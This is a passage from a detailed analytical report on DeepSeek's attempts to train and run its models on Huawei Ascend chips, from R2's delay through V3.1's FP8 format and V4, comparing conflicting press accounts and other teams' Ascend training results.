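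Labelling can continue while engineers fix a training cluster, so the total delay could be shorter than the sum of the two. If the chip problems caused a three-month delay and labelling a two-month one, a team working on both at once might lose only three months. This would explain how the FT could report a labelling problem and still have a source who considered Ascend the main reason for missing the May date.

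TrendForce summarized another explanation from the Chinese outlet Mydrivers, whose unnamed industry sources said that R2 needed much more training data than R1, that the data available in China was of relatively low quality, and that a severe shortage of high-end chips had slowed training. This is the weakest of the accounts. The Mydrivers article also reported that DeepSeek's "usage rate" had fallen from 50% to 3% since the start of the year, but TrendForce's summary doesn't explain what those percentages measure.

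The accounts mostly describe different parts of one delay. The failed Ascend attempt may well be why DeepSeek missed its May release date, though only one source said so directly. It explains less well why R2 was still unreleased in August, because by then DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia chips and Liang wanted a better model.

### What nobody reported

The FT's sources did not say which Ascend chip DeepSeek used, how many it used or how long the attempt lasted. They also did not say whether DeepSeek was pre-training a new model or post-training an existing one.

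The meaning of "successful" is unclear. A run might fail because it keeps crashing, is too slow to be worth finishing, or produces a poor model. Crashes would point to stability problems, while a poor model would point more to numerical errors, software or DeepSeek's own design choices.

Later articles added details that don't appear in the quoted FT passage or the same-day summaries. TweakTown's *Huawei pressure blamed for DeepSeek's next-gen AI model delay* identified the chip as the 910C and its replacement as Nvidia's H20. According to TechRadar's *Chaos at DeepSeek as R2 launch crashes into hardware problems*, officials had steered DeepSeek away from the H20.

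| Added detail | Where it appears | In the FT passage or closer summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used the Ascend 910C | TweakTown | "Ascend chips" |
| DeepSeek restarted training on H20s | The Register, via Slashdot; TweakTown | "Nvidia chips" |
| The attempt took months | The Register, via Slashdot | No length given |
| Huawei's engineers went to DeepSeek's data centres | Tom's Hardware | DeepSeek's office |
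| CANN was one of the problems | Tom's Hardware | "Inferior software" |
| Officials stepped in after the April H20 ban | SiliconANGLE | After R1's release in January |

Some of these additions are reasonable guesses. Complaints about Ascend's software would naturally include CANN. The 910C is also plausible, but uncertain. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. An attempt early in 2025 could have used either chip, and the 910C became more likely later in the year.

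SiliconANGLE places the officials' intervention after the H20 ban in mid-April, which fits less well with a May release. DeepSeek would have had about six weeks at most to change chips, train R2 and release it. The FT's sources said the officials approached DeepSeek soon after R1 came out, which leaves a more realistic amount of time.

Even that timetable is tight for pre-training. A cluster of 2,048 910Cs running at 20% utilization would take about 120 days to repeat V3's pre-training. That is the whole period from the end of January to the end of May, so there would be no time left to adapt the code, post-train the model or test it.

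DeepSeek could have shortened the job with a larger cluster. Using 8,192 chips would cut the 120 days to 30 if utilization held up, though a cluster four times as large would also fail about four times as often. Or DeepSeek might have planned to build R2 the way it built R1, by applying reinforcement learning to a model it had already pre-trained. In that case, the failed Ascend run could have been post-training. The timetable makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because R2's size and the attempt's start date are unknown.

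Huawei's AI teams were busy with inference until the end of April, so DeepSeek may have had to compete for their time if it began its attempt soon after R1's release.

### What became of R2

The FT reported that R2 might appear within weeks. A week later, DeepSeek instead released V3.1, which Fortune (2025) covered as a rival to OpenAI's GPT-5. V3.1 had a hybrid reasoning mode, so it could answer directly or reason at length first. DeepSeek had previously offered V3 for direct answers and R1 for reasoning, so it had less need for a separate R2 once one model did both.

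V3.1 was probably not R2 under another name. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek built it from an earlier saved version of V3 rather than pre-training a new model. Some of the data or reinforcement learning methods intended for R2 may have gone into V3.1, but DeepSeek has not explained what happened to that work.

DeepSeek never released a model called R2. Its next major generation was V4, which it previewed in April 2026. The Information later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the effort, that despite the failure DeepSeek had decided to train some smaller models on Huawei chips, while keeping Nvidia's for its largest and most powerful ones.

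## Models fitted to Chinese chips, from V3.1 to V4

In the eight months after the Financial Times reported the failure with R2, DeepSeek made its models easier to run on Chinese chips, while reportedly still training its main models on Nvidia chips. The first change came in V3.1, released on August 21, 2025. By V4's release in April 2026, Huawei's chips could run a new DeepSeek model on the day it was released.

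### The UE8M0 format in V3.1

DeepSeek wrote in its notes on V3.1 that it trained the model "using the UE8M0 FP8 scale data format" for weights and activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. In a comment under its WeChat announcement, the company said it intended the format for the next generation of Chinese chips, which would be out soon. More than 2,800 Chinese stocks rose after the comment, according to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*.

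FP8 numbers cover a narrow range. In E4M3, the variant DeepSeek uses (one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits), the largest value is 448 and the smallest positive value is about 0.002. Many numbers in a model are smaller than that, so engineers split the numbers into blocks and store one scaling factor with each block. Dividing by the factor brings the block into FP8's range, and multiplying by it restores the original size.

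UE8M0 is a format for the scaling factor. The numbers inside the block stay in E4M3 or a similar eight-bit format, as Longport's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?* points out. The name describes the bits: unsigned, eight for the exponent, none for the fraction. Without fraction bits, the factor can only be a power of two:

scaling factor = 2^(stored code − 127)

The code runs from 0 to 254, with 255 reserved for invalid values. The factor needs no sign because it is always positive.

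Suppose a block contains the numbers 3, 0.7 and 0.004. To use FP8's full range, dividing by the factor should turn the largest number into 448, so the ideal factor is 3 ÷ 448, or about 0.0067. UE8M0 can't store that value. The nearest power of two below it, 2⁻⁸, is too small, because 3 ÷ 2⁻⁸ is 768, which exceeds the limit of 448. The next power up, 2⁻⁷ (about 0.0078), works, and the chip stores it as code 120.

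| Original number | Divided by 2⁻⁷ | Nearest E4M3 value | Restored number | Restored number with the ideal factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 384 | 384 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 89.6 | 88 | 0.6875 | 0.6964 |
| 0.004 | 0.512 | 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.0042 |

The ideal factor gives a better result for 0.7 and a worse one for 0.004 because of how those two numbers happen to round. UE8M0 consistently loses some range, however. Rounding the factor up can leave almost half of the interval from zero to 448 unused, but this removes only one of the roughly 18 doublings that E4M3 covers.

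In return, the hardware gets simpler. The stored value 384 is 1.5 × 2⁸, so multiplying it by 2⁻⁷ only requires adding the exponents, 8 and −7, which gives 1.5 × 2¹, or 3. A factor with fraction bits would require a full multiplication.

The memory saving is small. Architects' Tech Alliance, in *How DeepSeek‑V3.1's New FP8 Precision Supercharges Domestic Chip Performance*, put it at up to 75%, but Longport explains that this figure applies only to the scaling factors, which shrink from 32 bits to 8. A block of 32 numbers with its scaling factor shrinks from 288 bits to 264, a saving of about 8%. With 128 numbers in a block, the saving is about 2%.

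### What the format reveals about training

The comment on WeChat suggests that DeepSeek knew something about unreleased Chinese chips. According to Jiang's *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency*, the comment did not name their maker. Huawei was a plausible candidate, since it presented the Ascend 950, its first chip with FP8, the following month. But IT Services Circle's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It’s Boosting China’s Next‑Gen AI Chips* also listed Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads as companies adopting the format.

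The format does not show that DeepSeek trained V3.1 on a Chinese chip. It comes from a 2023 standard of the Open Compute Project, a hardware group that Meta founded with Intel, Rackspace and others. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also support it. Software can use it on the older H800 as well, because its scaling factors are powers of two, which can be stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers.

The format is, if anything, evidence against a link to Ascend. The 910B and 910C have no FP8 arithmetic, so DeepSeek could not have trained V3.1 in its stated format on either chip without emulating FP8, which would have made training much slower. Goldman (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, described the model as tuned for Chinese-made chips, but the chips DeepSeek had in mind were not yet on sale.

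V3.1 was also a modest test of the format. DeepSeek trained the original V3 on another 839 billion tokens so that it could handle longer text, then post-trained it. Those tokens equal less than 6% of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train V3.

Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) argued that investors seemed to have misunderstood the comment. Its headline offers a more sensible reading, that DeepSeek was encouraging Chinese chipmakers to support FP8. Publishing a popular model in this format gave them a reason to do so, because customers using chips that supported it could run DeepSeek's weights directly, without the conversion that V3 had required on Ascend.

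### Training smaller models on Ascend

About a week after V3.1 came out, The Information reported in *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models* that DeepSeek would train some smaller models on Huawei chips and its largest on Nvidia's. It said the decision followed government pressure on Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips. Gülen (2025) covered the report on September 1 in *DeepSeek shifts smaller AI to Huawei chips*.

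The division makes engineering sense. At the 12 bytes per parameter that DeepSeek's method needed for V3, the weights, gradients and optimizer data of a hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model would take up 84 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single 910C. Training the model on 2 trillion tokens would take about 24 days on 256 of those chips at 20% utilization. A cluster of 256 chips also fails an eighth as often as one of 2,048, and an unsuccessful run would waste weeks of the small cluster's time but wouldn't delay a flagship model.

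The Information's sources described a decision, and no result of it is publicly known. DeepSeek has not identified any small model that it trained on Ascend, though such models might have been internal experiments not meant for release. The closest thing to a reported outcome is Huawei's statement, eight months later, that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4.

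### Same-day support for V3.2-Exp

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model, on September 29, 2025. It introduced a sparse form of attention, in which a small component called an indexer selects the most relevant earlier tokens and the model attends only to those. This takes much less computation on long texts but requires new kernels for each type of chip.

Ascend had those kernels on release day, and according to Tom's Hardware, so did chips from Cambricon and Hygon. DeepSeek published two sets of kernels, one in CUDA and one in TileLang, a programming language less closely tied to Nvidia. DeepSeek had also listed Ascend as supported hardware when it released V3, but many developers were still struggling to run V3 on Ascend two months later. Writing and testing kernels for a new kind of attention takes time, so Huawei's engineers almost certainly knew the design before the public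 did.

Users still needed a converted copy of the model to run it on Ascend, although Tom's Hardware concluded that the same model could run on Nvidia and Chinese chips with minimal changes. vLLM is an open-source program for running models, and its *DeepSeek-V3.2* instructions link to a version with weights and activations compressed to eight bits. This version fits on one server with 1,024 gigabytes of chip memory or two with 512 gigabytes each. The 16-bit version of V3 had required 32 chips.

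### V4 and the chipmakers

DeepSeek published a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, in two sizes, Pro and Flash. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives their parameters and training data. The last row of the table below estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter per token.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
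| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Approximate pre-training operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Pro took almost three times as much computing as V3. Flash is small only compared with Pro, since its pre-training took about three quarters as much computing as V3's.

AI developers usually show a major model to Nvidia and AMD before its release, so that both can prepare their software. In February 2026, Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek had not done this with V4, and had instead given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks. Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond, and Reuters could not determine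 DeepSeek's reason.

The head start did little visible harm to Nvidia. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to make software run well on a chip from months to weeks. According to Nvidia, two widely used open-source serving programs had instructions for running V4 on its Blackwell chips the day the model came out. The Chinese companies gained time to prepare, which they needed more than Nvidia did because their software was less mature.

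### Ascend in the V4 technical report

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a method for running the expert layers that DeepSeek "validated" on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs (neural processing units, Huawei's term for its AI chips). According to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), an article on the Hangzhou city government's English site, no earlier DeepSeek technical report had put the two kinds of chip side by side in this way.

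The method deals with the traffic between chips in a mixture-of-experts model. In each expert layer, the chips send tokens to their experts, do two rounds of matrix multiplication and send the results back. DeepSeek's kernel splits the experts into small groups, which it calls waves. While a chip calculates one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. If the calculation takes longer than the transfers, the transfers add almost no time.

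Whether that works depends on the ratio between a chip's computing speed and its link speed. In V4-Pro, each token sent to an expert needs 6 × h × d operations and 3 × h bytes of traffic, where h is the size of the token's data and d, which is 3,072, is the inner width of an expert. Dividing one by the other gives the condition:

computing speed ÷ link speed ≤ 2 × d = 6,144 operations per byte

A 910C performs about 800 TFLOPS and has a link speed of 800 gigabytes per second, a ratio of 1,000 operations per byte. Even if eight-bit arithmetic doubled the computing speed and only half the link speed were available, the ratio would be 4,000. By this test, the 910C's fast links are more than adequate. But the test covers only expert traffic inside a group of closely linked chips, not the exchange of gradients across a large training cluster.

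DeepSeek reports that the method made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong alternatives that did not merge the steps, and delay-sensitive jobs up to 1.96 times faster. It does not give separate results for Ascend, and at the time it published only the CUDA version of the kernel. One of the delay-sensitive jobs it mentions is generating sample answers for reinforcement learning, so the method could also help with post-training, but DeepSeek does not say it did this work on Ascend.

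Other parts of *DeepSeek-V4* suggest that DeepSeek still developed its models mainly on Nvidia hardware. Its engineers checked new kernels against hand-written CUDA versions and matched the arithmetic of Nvidia's compiler closely enough to get bit-identical results. The paper also mentions "our GPU cluster" when describing post-training, which probably means Nvidia chips, since it calls Huawei's chips NPUs.

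V4's training also had problems that would have been much harder to diagnose on unfamiliar hardware. The error score repeatedly jumped, and restoring an earlier saved copy of the model helped only for a while. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It found two remedies but could not fully explain why they worked. One was to choose each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This slowed training by about 20%, so the system switched it on only after a jump and later switched it off. The other was to cap extreme values inside the experts.

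DeepSeek wrote kernels that produce bit-for-bit identical results whenever engineers repeat a calculation, so that the cause of such jumps would be easier to find. Results are easiest to keep identical when a whole run uses one kind of chip, which gave DeepSeek another reason to keep its largest models on hardware it knew.

### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it had used to train V4, as Baptista and Wang wrote for Reuters on the day of the release. Other accounts disagree:

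| Account | Chips it names | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, December 2025 | Smuggled Nvidia Blackwells | Unnamed sources |
| US official, February 2026 | Nvidia Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia | Undisclosed government information |
| Huawei, April 2026 | Ascend, for part of V4-Flash's training | Company statement |
| Fortune, April 2026 | Ascend | Attributed to DeepSeek |
| Tom's Hardware, on the V4 release | Ascend | Stated as fact |

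The first account of DeepSeek using Nvidia's Blackwell chips appeared four months before the release. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information's sources said DeepSeek was using the chips to develop an upcoming model. They said companies first installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them, and that after server manufacturers had inspected the sites, the equipment was taken apart and shipped to China.

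In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Reuters presented the official's remarks as confirmation of The Information's story, but it is unclear whether the two accounts rest on separate evidence.

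DeepSeek could have pre-trained V4-Pro without Blackwells in about 33 days if it had the 10,000 H800s that Tom's Hardware credited it with in 2025 and used them all as efficiently as it had used 2,048 for V3. Blackwells would still have been useful, because DeepSeek would also have needed chips for experiments, post-training and its public service. The calculation suggests only that an all-Hopper V4 was possible, which is not evidence against the official's account.

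According to Reuters, the official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs of its American chips and publicly claim to have trained on Huawei's. Fortune (2026) then wrote that DeepSeek "said it used" Ascend processors to train V4. Such a statement would match the predicted public claim, but Fortune's account contradicts Baptista and Wang's report of the same day. Tom's Hardware went further and wrote that DeepSeek avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely by training V4 on Ascend.

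These two articles are the least convincing accounts. DeepSeek's method for post-training V4 reused its existing FP8 training system, which the 910B and 910C cannot run directly. The Ascend 950 supports FP8, but Huawei planned it for 2026, and DeepSeek was already giving V4 to chipmakers by February of that year. Pre-training V4-Pro on Ascend would have required either a separate 16-bit version of the system or a large, very early supply of the new chips. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news service, also wrote in November 2026 that DeepSeek had so far used Ascend mainly for inference.

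Huawei's own claim is much narrower and easier to believe. In a separate Reuters article, Baptista reported that Huawei said hours after the release that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training. The article doesn't include which stage or how large a part. In its summary of Huawei's support for V4, TrendForce mentions only example code for fine-tuning. Customers can use that code to adjust the finished model, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained anything on Ascend.

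DeepSeek could have used Huawei's chips for several parts of post-training. It first trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding. A final model then learned from all of them by generating answers and comparing its predictions with theirs. Each specialist is a separate job, and generating answers is inference, so DeepSeek could have moved some of this work to Ascend without splitting one training run between two kinds of chip. Neither company has described doing this. Part of Flash's pre-training may also have run on Ascend, although the missing FP8 support makes that less likely.

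On balance, the evidence suggests that DeepSeek did most of V4's training on Nvidia chips, though it may have done some of the work on Flash on Ascend. The evidence about which Nvidia chips it used is much weaker.

### Running V4 on Ascend

On the day of the release, Huawei announced that its "entire Ascend supernode product line" supported V4 (a supernode is the same thing as a SuperPoD). Baptista and Wang report that Huawei credited close technical work with DeepSeek. TrendForce reported that the support covered both Pro and Flash on the Ascend A2, A3 and 950 systems, and called V4 the first model that Chinese chips had collectively supported from day one. V3.2-Exp arguably fits that description too, since Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon all supported it at release.

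V4 extended the approach of V3.1's number format. During post-training, DeepSeek prepared the expert weights for MXFP4, a four-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares one power-of-two scaling factor. Before scaling, each weight takes one of 15 values from −6 to 6. For most calculations in training, DeepSeek converted these weights back to FP8, and the power-of-two factors let it do this without further rounding. For example, the four-bit value 3 with a factor of 2⁻² becomes 0.75, which FP8 can store exactly.

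Mujtaba pointed out in *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support* that Huawei's two planned Ascend 950 chips, the 950PR and the 950DT, have instructions for MXFP4. If all of V4-Pro's weights used this format, they would take up about 0.85 terabytes. In an eight-bit format, the practical choice on the 910C, they take up about 1.6 terabytes, so at least 13 chips are needed to hold the weights alone. V4 could therefore run on Huawei's older systems, but its design suited the 950 much better. It also suited Nvidia's Blackwell, because that chip supports MXFP4 too.

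Flash is far easier to fit. The Ascend instructions in vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* specify a single server with eight 64-gigabyte chips, the kind of machine that had been too small for V3 even after compression. At eight bits per weight, Flash takes up about 284 of the server's 512 gigabytes, which leaves room for the data the model stores while running.

V4's attention design reduces that data on any chip. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the key-value cache that V3.2 would need. The cache shares each chip's memory with the model's weights, so a smaller cache lets the chip handle more requests at once.

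Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Baptista that DeepSeek's models could perform similarly on Huawei and Nvidia hardware. The article includes no measurements to support this, and Huawei's statement of support shows only that its systems could run V4. The number of users those systems could serve depended on how many of them existed.

In a notice on its page for API customers, which Cailian Press later quoted, DeepSeek itself acknowledged that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how much traffic the Pro service could handle. It expected to cut Pro's price substantially once Ascend 950 SuperPoDs shipped in volume in the second half of 2026.

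At launch, Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash, according to Baptista. Pro has only 3.8 times as many active parameters and 5.6 times as many in total, so the extra work of running Pro probably doesn't account for the whole price gap. A high price would also have steered customers towards Flash while capacity was short, which fits DeepSeek's explanation.

In the notice, DeepSeek tied the price of its service to deliveries of a Huawei product. It had run that service on H800s in early 2025. It now expected to depend on Ascend chips for inference with its largest model, although the notice did not mention using them for training.

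## What other teams have trained on Ascend

DeepSeek's failure in 2025 could have come from a limit of the Ascend chips or from a lack of experience with them. Other teams' results help distinguish between these explanations. By the time the Financial Times reported the failure that August, Huawei had published papers on two large language models it had trained on thousands of Ascend chips.

### Huawei's Pangu models

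In April 2025, Huawei's Pangu team published *Pangu Ultra*, which describes a dense model that uses all 135 billion of its parameters for every token. Huawei pre-trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times V3's total and about a tenth more than V4-Pro's. Each chip had 64 gigabytes of memory and each server held eight chips, which is consistent with the 910B.

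The team ran 128 copies of the model, each spread over eight servers. The eight chips in a server shared the work of each layer. Sharing a layer needs the most communication, so this traffic stayed on the fast links inside the server. Within a copy, each server held a different group of layers and passed its results to the next server over a slower network.

In such a chain, the last server has nothing to do until the first results reach it. With p groups of layers and n small batches per training step, the idle share is:

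idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

Each copy of the model ran on a chain of eight groups of chips and received 16 of the 2,048 sequences in a full batch, so the chips would have been idle for 7 ÷ 23, or about 30%, of the time. Huawei then gave each chip six small slices of the model instead of one large one. Work reached the end of the chain sooner, as if there were 96 small batches instead of 16, and the idle share fell to 7 ÷ 103, or 6.8%.

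This and careful balancing of the slices brought MFU (the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes to useful work) to about 43%. Better kernels raised it above 52%. One kernel breaks a large matrix multiplication into pieces and sends the finished pieces to other chips while it calculates the rest.

The error score never jumped during pre-training. The Pangu team credits the model's design, especially an extra step that keeps each layer's output within a steady range. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, the new design eliminated the jumps that the usual one produced. The lack of jumps is therefore mainly evidence about the model, although frequent undetected calculation errors would probably have disturbed the score.

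The paper's chapter on the training system covers speed but does not give a failure rate for the chips. At 52% utilization, the run would have taken between 73 and 98 days, depending on which estimate of the 910B's speed is right. Even if each chip failed only once in 1,000 days, 8,192 of them would have had roughly 600 or more failures in that time, so Huawei must have had a workable way to recover from them.

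*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which the same team published a month later, is more relevant to DeepSeek because the model closely resembles V3. It has 718 billion parameters and 256 specialist experts per layer, and each token uses eight of those experts. Huawei chose its dimensions by simulating about 10,000 designs on the 910B. One of the eight best designs had the same width and number of layers and experts as V3, but Huawei picked a slightly wider one that made better use of the chip. It also favoured dimensions divisible by 256, because the chip's matrix cores multiply 16-by-16 blocks of numbers and these dimensions fill every block.

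Huawei trained this model on about 6,000 chips at an MFU of 30.0%, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with about 4,000. Much of the work went into the traffic between experts. A group of experts occupied 32 chips in four servers. In the standard method, a chip sends each token to its eight experts separately, so up to eight copies can cross the slow network between servers. Huawei instead sent one copy to each of the other three servers and distributed it from there over the fast internal links. The chips did most of this sending while doing other calculations.

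Busy experts also slowed training, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. A common shortcut is to skip tokens when an expert has too many. Huawei found that this would have skipped about 8% of the tokens in the large model, compared with 6% in a 20-billion-parameter one. It decided to keep all the tokens, predict which experts would be busy and move experts between chips to even out the load.

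In 2025, Huawei could train a model like V3 on Ascend, but it needed far more chips and time than DeepSeek did with H800s. Huawei's cluster of 6,000 Ascend 910Bs processed 1.46 million tokens per second, while DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s processed about 3.2 million when training V3. At Huawei's speed, training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 117 days, compared with DeepSeek's 54. Much of the gap comes from the 910B itself, whose peak speed is only 30% to 40% of the H800's.

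In July 2025 a dispute broke out over whether another model, Pangu Pro MoE, was original. An anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that the model's weights were suspiciously similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei denied basing the model on another company's. An unsigned post by someone claiming to work on Pangu then made wider accusations against the programme. The dispute matters here because a team that starts from existing weights can skip much of pre-training. But it has little bearing on the speed figures, since a training step takes the same amount of work whatever the starting weights.

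### Models from outside Huawei

Other Chinese developers have said that they trained models without Nvidia chips. iFlytek, best known for speech recognition, said in 2025 that it had trained its reasoning model Spark X1 entirely on Chinese hardware, using a training platform it had developed with Huawei. Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops language models, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image on Ascend from start to finish.

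*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that understands and generates images. Its developers adapted code first written for GPUs, and trained, tested and ran the model entirely on Ascend. Part of the conversion was easy because they could add a single command that redirects requests meant for Nvidia chips to Ascend, instead of rewriting each request.

Other parts took more care because some GPU operations were missing and some combined kernels interpreted their inputs differently. For example, the developers packed several training examples into one sequence and used a mask to control which tokens could attend to each other. They chose a version of the attention calculation that passes the mask to the kernel exactly as written. If the kernel had misread the mask, examples could have influenced one another without causing a crash, and the model would have trained on the wrong task. The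 developers also found that memory per chip was the main limit on their training setup.

*Intern Lumina U2* suggests that by late 2026 a team could move GPU code to Ascend without rewriting it from scratch, though an image model is a less demanding test than a flagship language model.

### The Shenzhen post-training project

V4-Pro is the largest DeepSeek model publicly known to have been trained on Ascend. On June 5, 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a local team had post-trained the finished model on 910C chips. The team came from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (also called Hetao College), the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and Huawei. DeepSeek was not among the partners. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that the cluster had at least 1,000 chips.

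The government said that MFU was above 30% and that key training operations had become 14% more efficient, as reported in 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026). It described the post-training as "full-parameter", meaning the team adjusted every weight. Methods that use fewer resources leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. Like pre-training, full-parameter training needs a gradient and optimizer data for all 1.6 trillion weights.

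The team published its technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in July. It was adapting V4 to operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport planning. The team first used continued pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token in specialist documents, and then trained the model on about 10,000 worked examples. Each step of continued pre-training does the same kind of work as a step of ordinary pre-training, but it starts with a model that can already write, reason and program.

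With publicly available training code, V4-Pro reached an MFU of only 11.67%. The engineers found that communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. Traffic between experts, which fast links help most, accounted for less than 15% of that time. Nearly half came from combining results between chips that shared a layer or processed different data. More than a third came from passing results along the chain of layers, much of which was waiting.

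The engineers split attention layers across two processors instead of the original four, so there were fewer partial results to combine. They also had the chips run the expert that every token uses while waiting for information on where to send tokens for the other experts. To free memory on the chips, they kept optimizer data in the servers' main memory and fetched each piece shortly before it was needed.

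They decided against a variant of the schedule DeepSeek had used for V3, which had worked well on Nvidia chips. It would have required each processor to hold two sections of the model, and the processors were already using 52 to 55 of their 64 gigabytes of memory. The schedule mainly helps by hiding the delay from expert traffic, which was a small problem on this machine.

The chip's efficiency varied widely between calculations. Its matrix cores were busy 85% to 95% of the time during the main matrix multiplications. The kernel for the backward pass of V4's sparse attention took 17% of all computing time but spent less than a tenth of that calculating. It spent most of the rest moving data, fetching earlier text again for each token even though neighbouring tokens usually attend to almost the same text.

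The engineers built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to rewrite such kernels. Its version of the attention kernel handled neighbouring tokens together and ran about 1.2 times as fast. Merging long sequences of small operations gave larger gains. In one part of the expert layers, a single merged kernel replaced six separate operations in the forward pass and ran almost nine times as fast. After all these changes, MFU reached 34.22%.

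This is good evidence that software was a large part of the problem. The hardware was the same before and after, and it worked efficiently on ordinary matrix multiplication, for which Huawei had mature kernels. The slowest parts were the newest features of DeepSeek's design.

### What the Shenzhen figures mean

A slow chip with a high MFU can still do less useful work per second than a fast chip with a lower MFU. The table converts MFU into useful operations per second, using the range of published peak speeds for each chip.

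| Training job | Chip | MFU | Useful speed per chip (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | Nvidia H800 | 38.9% | about 385 |
| Pangu Ultra, pre-training | Probably Ascend 910B | 52% | 153 to 208 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Probably Ascend 910B | 30.0% | 89 to 120 |
| V4-Pro, Shenzhen post-training | Ascend 910C | 34.2% | 259 to 274 |

The Shenzhen team got about 70% as much useful work from each 910C as DeepSeek had from each H800. At that speed, repeating V4-Pro's pre-training would take about 420 days on 1,000 chips, or six weeks on 10,000 if utilization did not fall in the larger cluster.

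The 14% improvement matters much less. If it means that key operations ran 14% faster, an operation that had taken 100 milliseconds would take 88. If these operations fill half of each training step, the whole step would be only about 6% shorter. The team could not have tripled MFU without the changes to communication and scheduling.

The training also made the model better at its new task, which suggests the calculations were sound. V4-Pro's average score on four operations research tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. Its scores on general tests mostly held steady or improved, though one on a test of Chinese knowledge fell slightly.

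There is less evidence on stability. Li and colleagues describe a run of V4-Flash that completed 800 steps on 64 chips (128 processors) without skipping a step or producing an invalid number. The run covered at most 840 million tokens, while DeepSeek had pre-trained Flash on 32 trillion. V3's pre-training took about 300 times as many steps on 32 times as many chips. A cluster that can finish the 800-step run might still fail too often for a job the size of V3's pre-training.

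### The account of a 384-chip run

China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (2026) gives a different size for the V4-Pro job. It reports that the job ran on a single group of 384 chips at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and completed more than 1,500 steps without interruption.

A job of that size was possible, because the weights, gradients and optimizer data take up 25.6 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, and the 384 chips have about 48 terabytes of memory. The paper's chip count and the government's figure could both be right if the job used one group within a larger cluster. *SLAI T-Rex* names the 384-chip CloudMatrix384 as its hardware, which fits that explanation. Counting processors instead of chips would not explain the gap, because 384 chips contain 768 processors, still fewer than 1,000.

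The 384-chip account has a serious weakness, however. The inference speeds it gives for V4-Pro, 6,688 and 1,943 tokens per second, are exactly those that Huawei and SiliconFlow had published for R1 ten months before V4 came out. It also includes the caveat that nobody had officially announced how many chips the post-training used. The figure of 384 may just be the standard size of the machine. The government's figure is the better guide to the size of the cluster, although the job may not have used all of it.

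The claim of 1,500 uninterrupted steps appears only in this weaker account. Even if it is correct, 1,500 steps is less than 1% of V3's pre-training steps.

### Had anyone pre-trained a top Chinese model on Chinese chips?

In its article on the V5 plan, Cailian Press wrote that Chinese chips were mainly used for inference and still had to improve for training. It noted that the Shenzhen project had not included pre-training, and argued that pre-training V5 on Ascend would be the first proof that a top Chinese model could complete this stage on Chinese hardware.

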